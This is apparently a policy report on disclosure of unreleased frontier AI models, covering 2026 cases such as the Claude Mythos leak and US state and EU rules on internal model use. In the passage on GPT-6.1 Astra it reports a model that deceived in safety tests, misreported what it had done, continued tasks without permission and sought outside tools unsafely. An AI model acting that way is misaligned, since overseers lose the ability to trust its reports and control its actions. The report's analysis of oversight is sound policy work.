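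The lists can show that many of the companies are in Beijing, but they do not record subsidies, so the explanation about local governments needs other evidence. The finding about private companies depends partly on what the lists cover, because private companies run most consumer chatbots, and a model that an army or a ministry uses internally would not appear. Counting entries also gives a leading model with millions of users the same weight as a local company's customer-service bot.

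Outsiders also cannot judge safety from the lists, because they cannot read the self-assessments or test results. Since the CAC announces only completed filings, they cannot tell how many companies it turned away or how long the others waited. A clinical trial register is more useful in this respect because it also includes trials that failed.

The most important omission concerns models that a company keeps for itself. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that China's generative AI measures apply to public services and not to internal research and use. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model far stronger than anything on the lists and put it to work on its own research without filing it. The EU's database has a similar gap, since a provider registers a system because of its use in an area such as hiring or policing, however capable the underlying model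 is. (Large general-purpose models come under a separate EU notification duty.)

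## How the public learns of unreleased frontier models

In 2026 the public learned of at least four powerful models before their release, none of them through a register or official notice. Anthropic accidentally exposed one through its website, and the Wall Street Journal reported another. OpenAI revealed two itself, one through a mathematical proof and the other through a warning that the model might be dangerous.

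### The Claude Mythos leak

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw early in training that a new model would probably be unusually capable. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This was the company's first such review. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model, the company wanted assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's internal systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

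The public learned of the model a month later because the software behind Anthropic's blog made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Close to 3,000 unpublished files were in the data store, and anyone who knew how to query it could retrieve them without logging in. Fortune, the magazine where Nolan works, told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March. Anthropic closed the store that day and blamed human error.

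One of the files was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that night that the draft described a finished model, larger than anything Anthropic sold and expensive to run. The draft also called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could attack software faster than defenders could repair it. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers, and that the model was its most capable so far.

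Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after staff had started using it. The company decided against a general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 has filters that block answers in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity and usually pass the question to a weaker model. Anthropic gave a version called Mythos 5 only to partners it had vetted.

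### What the leak changed

The news about Anthropic's Mythos was that the model was already finished and was well ahead of the best one on sale. People already assumed that a leading AI company would be working on its next model, so they would not have been surprised to hear only that one was in development. Anyone who had been judging the state of AI by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, learned that their picture was out of date. To learn this, they had to know roughly where Mythos ranked, but not how it worked.

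The leak also let Fortune ask Anthropic about a named model and print a confirmation the same day. Anthropic could easily have dismissed a general question about unreleased models.

The leaked warning about cyberattacks probably mattered more than the news that Mythos existed. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) attributes the regulatory scrutiny of Mythos to its capabilities, and reports that the Pentagon was still upholding a ban on it in September. The leak does not seem to have changed Anthropic's plans, since the draft post already proposed giving defenders early access and the company did much the same in April. The draft also had headings and a publication date, so the public would have heard about Mythos anyway, and the leak only brought the news forward by 12 days.

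The system card then disclosed details that the leak had not, including test results, some worrying actions by early versions, and the date internal use began, 24 February. In its March statement to Fortune, Anthropic had mentioned customers but not its own staff. Once the date was public, some outsiders noticed that Anthropic had updated its safety policy the same day and had apparently published a report on its models' risks along with it. The most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6, and they asked whether Mythos should have been included too.

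Anthropic may have a good answer. Its policy requires the reports to cover an internal model only if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and staff had only just received Mythos. But nobody outside the company could have asked the question without knowing when internal use began. A notice of existence meant to support this kind of check should include that date, for the same reason that a trial register needs completion dates.

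### A model revealed by a proof

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI revealed an unreleased model by announcing that it had made progress on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Mathematicians generally believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but OpenAI said the model had disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements that do substantially better. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The model was a general-purpose system, not one specialised for mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that the public could not use it.

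This was good evidence of what the model could do, but no evidence of how it behaved. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had paused access, written new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) identifies this as the model that did the work on Erdős's problem. Its persistence let it work on a hard problem for a long time, but also gave it more chances to do things its users did not want.

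Readers of the May announcement knew that the model existed, so they could have asked OpenAI whether it had ever misbehaved. But they had little reason to suspect that it had, and OpenAI had presented the model very favorably, as a company can when it chooses which of a model's qualities to reveal first.

### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's next disclosure came on 7 August, when it told the news site Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow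 as the models improve. Lawmakers were then stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. A run of security incidents at several companies probably gave them a stronger reason to do so than the news about Astra did.

OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses. It had already planned a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the successor was expected to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help.

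On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of its newest AI model. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to the summary of the Journal's findings in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

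The Mythos leak only preempted an announcement that was nearly ready, but OpenAI had cancelled the event where the public would normally have learned about GPT-6.1 Astra. If the Journal had not found out, the company could have skipped a version number, and few people would have wondered why.

A company that cancels a model's launch may still have the model. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI's own staff could therefore be using a model that the company considers unfit for customers. They may not be, but people can only ask about this if they know that the model exists.

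### Announcing a capability but not the method

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a rule for such cases. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. TIME published their article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which is also on the Foundation for American Innovation's website. They argued that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy if even experts do not know what companies are building, and they thought it conceivable that a company could build a system with world-changing capabilities more or less in secret.

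Their first measure would tell the public when a leading developer first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, but not how the developer achieved it. The notice could go through the government's AI Safety Institute, which could withhold the developer's name. Two of the other three measures would explain more about the models, by having companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow and their arguments that the models are safe. The last would protect whistleblowers.

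Kokotajlo and Ball would use each developer's own safety plan to decide what counts as a major capability. The government wouldn't need to write a definition, but judging by the 2026 cases, this approach would probably miss a lot.

| Model | How the public first learned of it | What happened next | Would the 2024 proposal have required a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Leak, 26 March | Restricted access from 7 April | Perhaps not |
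| OpenAI's mathematical model | Research result, 20 May | Failures disclosed on 20 July | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning, 7 August | Phased release from 3 September | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Newspaper report, 28 September | Launch cancelled | Probably not |

The proposal would clearly have applied to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's safety plan has a threshold for critical cyber capability and the company eventually concluded that the model had crossed it. OpenAI disclosed the model sooner than the proposal would have required, when it only suspected that the model had crossed the threshold.

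A disclosure duty that depended on the company's safety plan might have produced no notice about Mythos's cyber skills, its most striking capability. Those skills were the main reason for restricting the model, yet Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Under that policy, the system card assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Company safety plans do not usually track theorem proving as a danger either, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior rather than a new capability.

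A government could fix some of this by writing its own list of capabilities, though it would then have to predict which ones will matter. It could also require companies to give notice when they start using a model substantially more capable than any they sell. That rule would probably have covered Mythos in February.

### Whether to wait for a release

Some AI safety researchers think it would be a mistake to tie new disclosure duties to a model's release, which is when companies usually publish their safety findings. Companies are already rushing to get the model out at that point, so employees will do a quick, poor job of any extra task that blocks the launch. Much of the danger may also come before release, when a company uses the model itself or a thief could steal it. The duty would never apply to a model that is never released, and a demanding one might encourage companies to keep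 their best models to themselves.

These researchers would prefer regular reports, such as quarterly ones. The reports would also cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than the public ones and the company had been using it for longer than a set period. They would allow a delay of perhaps a few months, so that companies have time to decide what to write and don't have to reveal their launch plans. They are wary of requiring a report before internal use begins, because this would make the rush worse and companies would oppose it. Instead, regulators would use findings about one model as evidence about the next, which works only if progress is fairly gradual and safety measures have some margin. If AI development sped up a lot, the reports would have to be more frequent.

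This schedule would add very little for models headed for release. A quarterly list at the end of March would have named Mythos five days after the leak and a week before Anthropic did. With a three-month delay, the list would have appeared after the release of Fable 5. It would be much more useful for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which had no launch to reveal it.

The objection about rushed work is also much weaker for disclosing that a model exists than for explaining how it works. A good safety report takes weeks to write, but a company can state in a few minutes that a model exists and when staff began using it. A sensible rule could therefore require the short notice when internal use begins and the safety report some months later. Companies would still worry about revealing a forthcoming product, but a confidential filing would address most of that concern.

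Other researchers have proposed going far beyond either kind of notice, as part of a possible deal between the US and China to limit the pace of AI development. Under their preferred arrangement, the public could immediately see almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs, while the model weights and much of the training data would stay locked inside the data centres. They guess, very roughly, that 67% of new algorithms would leak to covert projects under this arrangement, compared with 47% if only the staff and government auditors inside a secure site could see the research, and 14% if nobody inside could leave or communicate with the outside.

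They accept the higher figure because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. With full openness, any expert could examine a company's argument that its model is safe, and governments would not have to depend on advice from the company's own employees. They also expect companies to race less, since a company gains little by finding a better algorithm if every competitor sees it at once. Disclosing only that a model exists does not reduce racing in this way, because competitors learn that a valuable advance is possible but not how to reproduce it.

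### Objections to announcing unreleased models

The worry that disclosing a system's existence could fuel racing deserves to be taken seriously, because a company that is unsure whether an expensive approach can work will be more willing to pay for it once it learns that a competitor has succeeded. The effect should be greatest for surprising capabilities, which are also the ones the public most needs to hear about.

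Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal reduces the problem by withholding the method and, if necessary, the developer's name. Anonymity would offer little protection, though, because so few companies train frontier models that competitors could often guess the developer. A better reply is that competitors usually find out soon anyway. Anthropic was already showing Mythos to customers when the leak occurred. By September OpenAI was claiming to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, but the two companies had been racing for years, and there is no evidence that the leak sped OpenAI up. This reply doesn't apply to a model that would otherwise stay secret for a year. In that case, a confidential filing with a government office is probably the better choice.

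Announcing a model might also tell thieves what to steal. A spy who reads that a finished model is far better than any other at breaking into computers knows that its weights are worth a great deal of effort. But hostile governments presumably try to break into the leading AI companies whether or not they know a model's name, and the announcement doesn't have to reveal where the weights are or how the company protects them. Anthropic kept its plans in a data store that was open to anyone, so at least in this case secrecy was a poor substitute for security. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August suggests a reasonable compromise. The company announced the possible danger together with a pause on the internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A rule could let a company briefly delay the announcement while it secures a model, if it files a confidential notice in the meantime.

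Some people will suspect that these announcements are just advertising, and they have grounds to, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers how powerful it is. The files that exposed Mythos included plans for a retreat at an English country manor where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were disagreeing openly about pauses while both prepared to go public, and Anthropic had filed its paperwork just over a week before it released Fable 5.

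The suspicion that companies announce unreleased models for publicity is a good reason to discount voluntary announcements, but a poor argument against a duty to disclose. A company seeking publicity will announce a proof that solves a famous problem and keep quiet about a model that lies about its work. A duty would cover both, just as the trial register covers drugs that fail as well as drugs that succeed. A short notice on a standard form, with no test scores or promotional language, would also be of little use as advertising.

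The practical objection is that a developer has far too many versions of its models to list. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model throughout training and also keeps, for testing, a version without any safeguards. Its staff used early versions of Mythos before the final one existed. If each snapshot needed an entry, the list would be so long that the important model would be hard to find.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, is a guide to the reports on internal use required under laws in California and New York and called for by an EU code. It suggests that a developer can generally concentrate on its most capable or highest-risk internal model, and should write a new report whenever it starts using one that is substantially more capable or riskier. A list disclosing only that models exist could work similarly, with one entry for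 each line of models, dated from its first wide internal use, and a new entry only after a substantial change.

The word "substantially" gives companies some room to cheat, since a company that wants to avoid a new entry can describe a large improvement as a minor update. Version numbers don't reliably show the size of a change. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a small revision of GPT-6 Astra but was supposed to be a major improvement. Capability alone isn't a sufficient test either, because a version without safeguards may need its own entry if it is no more capable than the version with them but riskier to have in use.

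## What the law makes developers declare about internal models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the internal use of frontier models, and an EU code of practice does too. All four make developers write about the risks of internal use, mostly for officials rather than the public. But none of the three state laws clearly requires a developer to disclose that a particular internal model exists.

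Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer already sells chatbots, earns several billion dollars a year and has offices in San Francisco, New York City and Chicago. In early 2027 the company trains Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March its staff start using Heron to write code and run experiments. On 31 August they switch to a successor, and the company never offers Heron to a customer.

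### California's public reports and confidential summaries

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But the company does not have to notify anyone that the run has started.

A developer's first public duty is to publish a report when it deploys a model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. This part is close to a disclosure that the model exists. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident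 of certain kinds.

Heron never needs such a report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. The company could also send Heron to outside testers without publishing anything, since the definition excludes sharing a model mainly for help developing or evaluating it. This exclusion might also cover early-access customers like those who tried Claude Mythos before its announcement, if they were mainly evaluating it.

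A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. The framework has to cover how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, so readers can infer that the company has or expects to have some, but it doesn't have to name any. Outsiders therefore assume that the company has an unreleased model, but hardly any suspect that a finished model is already doing much of its research. Pozen found the same problem with the atomic bomb.

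Kwon and Casper criticise California and New York for not defining what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The word could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much they rely on its output. The criticism is fair, but the word matters less for reporting than they suggest. The company's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally, but the duty to report to the state applies even if internal use isn't extensive.

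Under that duty, a large developer that has assessed the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally must summarise the assessment for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally once a quarter. This is the most likely way for a Californian official to hear about Heron, but the company has three lawful ways to avoid mentioning it in time:

- It could assess all its internal models together and report that the overall risk is low, without naming Heron or revealing that it is stronger than anything on sale.
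- It could write a framework that calls for an assessment only when use is extensive, and decide that 400 engineers are not enough. There would then be no assessment of Heron to summarise.
- It could choose a different schedule. The law allows any "reasonable" one, which the company specifies itself and communicates to the office in writing. If a yearly schedule counted as reasonable and ended in December, officials would first read about Heron four months after the company had stopped using it.

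An honest company would probably mention its strongest model in such a summary. But the law's reporting unit is the assessment, so an official who receives four summaries in a year can't tell whether they cover one model or ten.

The public cannot read the summaries. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and restricts access to officials with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for internal models. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

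SB 53 explicitly lets the emergency office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause omits the internal-use summaries. The office's annual report covers only incidents. A legislator might therefore never learn how many summaries the office has received or how many models they describe.

If a reporter asks the company whether it has a model stronger than the ones it sells, the company can decline to answer. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so if the company knew that Heron would help to build a biological weapon, it could not claim that none of its models would. Denying that Heron exists is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk, but it might break other laws, such as those that protect investors.

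An employee could reveal Heron, but SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Using a model in secret is legal, so SB 53 would not protect someone who revealed it only because they thought the public ought to know. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. All three are hard to get when nobody outside the company has heard of the model.

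### New York's list of developers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's rules, including the public report on release and the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments. But a developer needs the state's agreement to submit the summaries on any schedule other than every three months, so Heron's developer could not choose a yearly one by itself.

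New York also requires registration, under section 1428. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners, and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

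Heron's developer would have to file its statement in January 2027 because of the models it already sells. It would not have to change the statement when it trained Heron or when staff started or stopped using the model. Kwon and Casper make the general point that registration identifies developers but not the systems they run internally.

The list could still reveal a newcomer's first frontier model. If a carmaker or a hedge fund that had never released one appeared on the list, readers would know that the company had trained one or started to. Later models would not change the company's entry, so the list would not reveal them.

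The revenue threshold, which all three states set at $500 million in the previous calendar year, also exempts a newcomer that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. Such a laboratory has no customers, so its models are especially likely to stay internal. It would not have to register, publish a framework or send summaries about internal use. It would have to publish a report if it deployed a model, and it would have to report critical safety incidents. If Heron belonged to this laboratory and caused no such incident, the laboratory would not have to tell any official in the three states about it.

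A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of the smallest revenue that triggers the duty. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in Congress would charge at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in its testing programme. New York's attorney general might also be able to seek up to $1 million for a missing statement, the maximum for a first failure to transmit a required document. The low penalty for not registering hardly matters for a well-known developer, which gains nothing by staying off the list, but it matters more for a newcomer whose registration would reveal its plans.

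New York gives its officials more freedom than California does. They can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. Their annual report, which starts in 2028, may include any information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it does not compromise trade secrets or security. They could use it to publish the number of internal models developers have disclosed to them. That would reveal very little about any one company and give legislators a figure to follow from year to year.

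The Act exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from New York's public records law, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The equivalent reference in California's law cites the correct section. New York's drafters put the duty in a different place and may have forgotten to update the reference. Someone could use the mistake to argue that the reports are open to the public, though a court might well conclude that the legislature meant to protect them.

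### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it is the third state law of its kind and the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. It copies New York's register, except that companies must renew their statements annually. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares the three states' laws in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and reports that registration starts in January 2027, while the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028.

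Illinois law sets no separate start date for the duty to send internal-use summaries, so the duty presumably applies from January 2027. But until 2028 Illinois does not require companies to have the framework they would use to assess their internal models. Heron's developer must have a framework for California anyway, and would probably send Illinois the same summaries it sends California.

The company will have stopped using Heron by the time the first audits begin. If it had used Heron a year later, an outside auditor would have had a good chance of finding out. The auditor must check whether the company has complied with the section on internal use, and is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary to do so. To judge whether the quarterly summaries are complete, a careful auditor would ask which models the staff use and which ones the company has assessed. This is a much better check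 than a regulator can make from the summaries alone, because the company chooses what to put in them.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the report does not have to list the internal models that the auditor came across. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version. The auditor could therefore know about Heron without the state knowing about it.

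### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, which seems to exclude Heron. Drawing on earlier legal work, Kwon and Casper describe how the Act could still apply. The Act counts supplying an AI system for one's own use as putting it into service. Under one of its recitals, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that connects Heron to its code and lets it run experiments has arguably done this. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company developing commercial models should not qualify.

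Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. If Heron is covered, the Code requires the company to manage the most serious risks throughout the model's life. But Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The company has to submit the detailed report on an individual model only when it places that model on the market.

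The two parts of their reading are hard to reconcile. If building Heron into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, it should trigger the detailed report too, and European regulators would learn far more about Heron than any American state would. Otherwise, it is unclear why the Code covers Heron at all. Companies will prefer the second interpretation until a regulator or court rejects it. A separate EU duty to notify the authorities about very large models depends mainly on training compute, but it raises the same question about models that stay inside the company.

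| Regime | What Heron's developer must send or publish in 2027 | Must it name Heron? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework | No | Everyone |
| California | Summaries of internal-use assessments | No | State officials who need to know |
| New York | Framework | No | Everyone |
| New York | Statement about the company | No | State officials; the list of filers is public |
| New York | Summaries of internal-use assessments | No | Authorised officials, and agencies they share them with |
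| Illinois | Statement about the company | No | State officials; the list of filers is public |
| Illinois | Summaries of internal-use assessments | No | State officials who need to know |
| EU code | Safety framework | No | Regulators |
| EU code | Model report, if internal use counts as placing on the market | Yes | Regulators |

### Notices that something is missing

The state laws contain one true existence disclosure, which covers redacted information rather than models. A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the transparency rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction in the published version and keep the full text for five years. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical wording.

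A redaction notice turns a deep secret into a shallow one, meaning that readers know the secret exists but don't know its details. If a company's framework has a gap labelled "security measures for a model under development, removed to protect cybersecurity", readers know roughly what is missing and can ask about it, whereas they wouldn't know about an unmarked deletion.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. After examining internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

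Outsiders can't check the estimate against the withheld evidence, but they know that the evidence exists, that METR has seen it, and why Anthropic withheld it. Someone who didn't know about the redactions would judge the estimate by the remaining evidence and might reasonably conclude that METR had little support for it.

In Dye's model, a company can hide bad news because outsiders are unsure whether it has any evidence. A redaction notice removes that doubt, so readers have more reason to suspect the worst. With these redactions, they have less need to guess, because METR read the evidence and published its conclusion. A company that redacts its own report deserves more suspicion if no outsider has read the full version.

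The state rules would probably not have required a notice in METR's assessment, because they cover documents that developers publish to comply with the law, and this one was METR's. A larger gap is that a company has to explain a passage it redacts, but not a subject it never wrote about. Since none of the published documents has to mention Heron, the company can leave it out without redacting anything. The laws also require a company to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns" behind it, so a notice may contain little more than "removed for security reasons". Even that would disclose more than a Glomar response, which does not reveal whether there is anything to withhold.

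### Putting the model on the form

New York may be able to fix much of this without a new law. Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. So the office could ask each developer to list the frontier models its staff use and when they started using each one. Illinois law has similar wording about its own form. California has no register of developers, but its emergency office must set up a way to submit internal-use summaries, and could include boxes for the model's name and the date of first use.

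Developers might object that the legislature specified what the New York statement must identify, and that a list of secret models is very different from a list of addresses and owners. This objection is serious, and the office would be in a stronger legal position if it made a rule instead of just changing the form. It would also have to protect the answers, because the Act's exemption from the public records law covers reports of incidents and internal-use assessments but does not mention the disclosure statements. A company would probably insist on an assurance that its list would stay confidential.

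The office would then need to decide what triggers these duties. Kwon and Casper suggest criteria such as whether a system performs work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with fewer safeguards than a public model. These criteria track the risk well, but a regulator can't easily verify them from outside. A fixed threshold for the total computation used to run a model would be harder to manipulate, but it might include a harmless model with many users and miss a dangerous one with few.

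They also worry that periodic reports can't keep up with internal models, which change continuously. Suppose the company trains Heron further on its own code in April, and in June allows it to start training runs by itself. Each change might look minor, but an assessment from March would no longer describe the model accurately. This is a bigger problem for disclosing how a model works than for disclosing that it exists. A notice that staff have used Heron since 1 March stays true however the company modifies the model, and gives an official a reason to ask in July what has changed.

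To write the explanation, the company could follow the guide that Maheshwari and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and produce a report in March to argue that Heron is safe to use internally. The report would give indicators for several risk factors, covering dangers from both the model and insiders. The material on insiders would mainly go to regulators in confidence, presumably because it could help someone misuse or steal the model. But the guide is not binding, and a company that follows it could still send California a short summary that leaves out the model's name.

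Supporters of the state laws see them as a way to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a similar view of SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report advises California to choose carefully at the start which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident information, because these choices will shape the system for years.

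Verification is weak for internal models. Kwon and Casper find no systematic way to verify compliance in SB 53, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the law's text supports them. The emergency office receives summaries, but the law gives it no power to inspect the underlying tests or to ask for a list of models. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A form with a field for each model's name would be a simple first step, since an official cannot verify an assessment of a model she has never heard of.

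California has begun to consider much stronger rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November from the Governor of California, announced recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for transparency into how companies automate AI research. If the legislature adopted them, an outside tester would know about Heron before the company's staff began to rely on it. The state has also passed a law to create a public register of AI auditors, but it does not yet have even a confidential list of the frontier models that companies use internally.

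SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, which they usually can't do when the model is secret.

Congress could make the states' approach national. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt the main state rules, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and bar states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the blueprint appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. One federal register would be simpler for companies than two state ones, and it would cover developers with no presence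 in New York or Illinois. But if Congress copied the state laws unchanged, the register would list companies without their internal models, and New York might lose the power to add a question about them to its form.

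## Declaring large training runs and computing clusters

None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a company to declare a particular training run, and New York's filing identifies only the developer. The EU requires a notice about each very large model, sometimes before training starts. The US federal government was building a similar system, which also covered computing clusters, until a new president cancelled it in January 2025.

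### Why regulators count operations

A duty to disclose that began only when a model became dangerous would begin late, because nobody can be sure what a model can do until after training. Training compute is much easier to know in advance, because a company has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months and must work out roughly how much computation it needs before it starts. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore expect companies to estimate the total before the main training run.

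Compute also leaves physical traces. A company has to buy the chips from a supplier and house them in a building with a large power supply and cooling equipment. Because satellites can photograph a large data centre, a company can't hide one as easily as a new algorithm known to only a few employees.

The usual estimate of the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of them at a time, and for those P should be the number of active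 parameters.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

An initial training run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 in the US state laws. The developer might then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If this takes another 9 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.08 × 10^26. That passes the state threshold too, provided the law counts the second stage, which used five-sixths of the compute.

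California counts later training towards the total, as Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data, even data the company throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the company trains on the best ten, the company must count the compute used to write all 100.

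A company can also calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In the Commission's example, Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 20,000 of these chips would finish the first stage of the example in about three weeks. Officials have good reason to ask about clusters as well as models, because if they know how many chips a company has, they can work out an upper limit on what it could have trained.

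### The American system that ended in 2025

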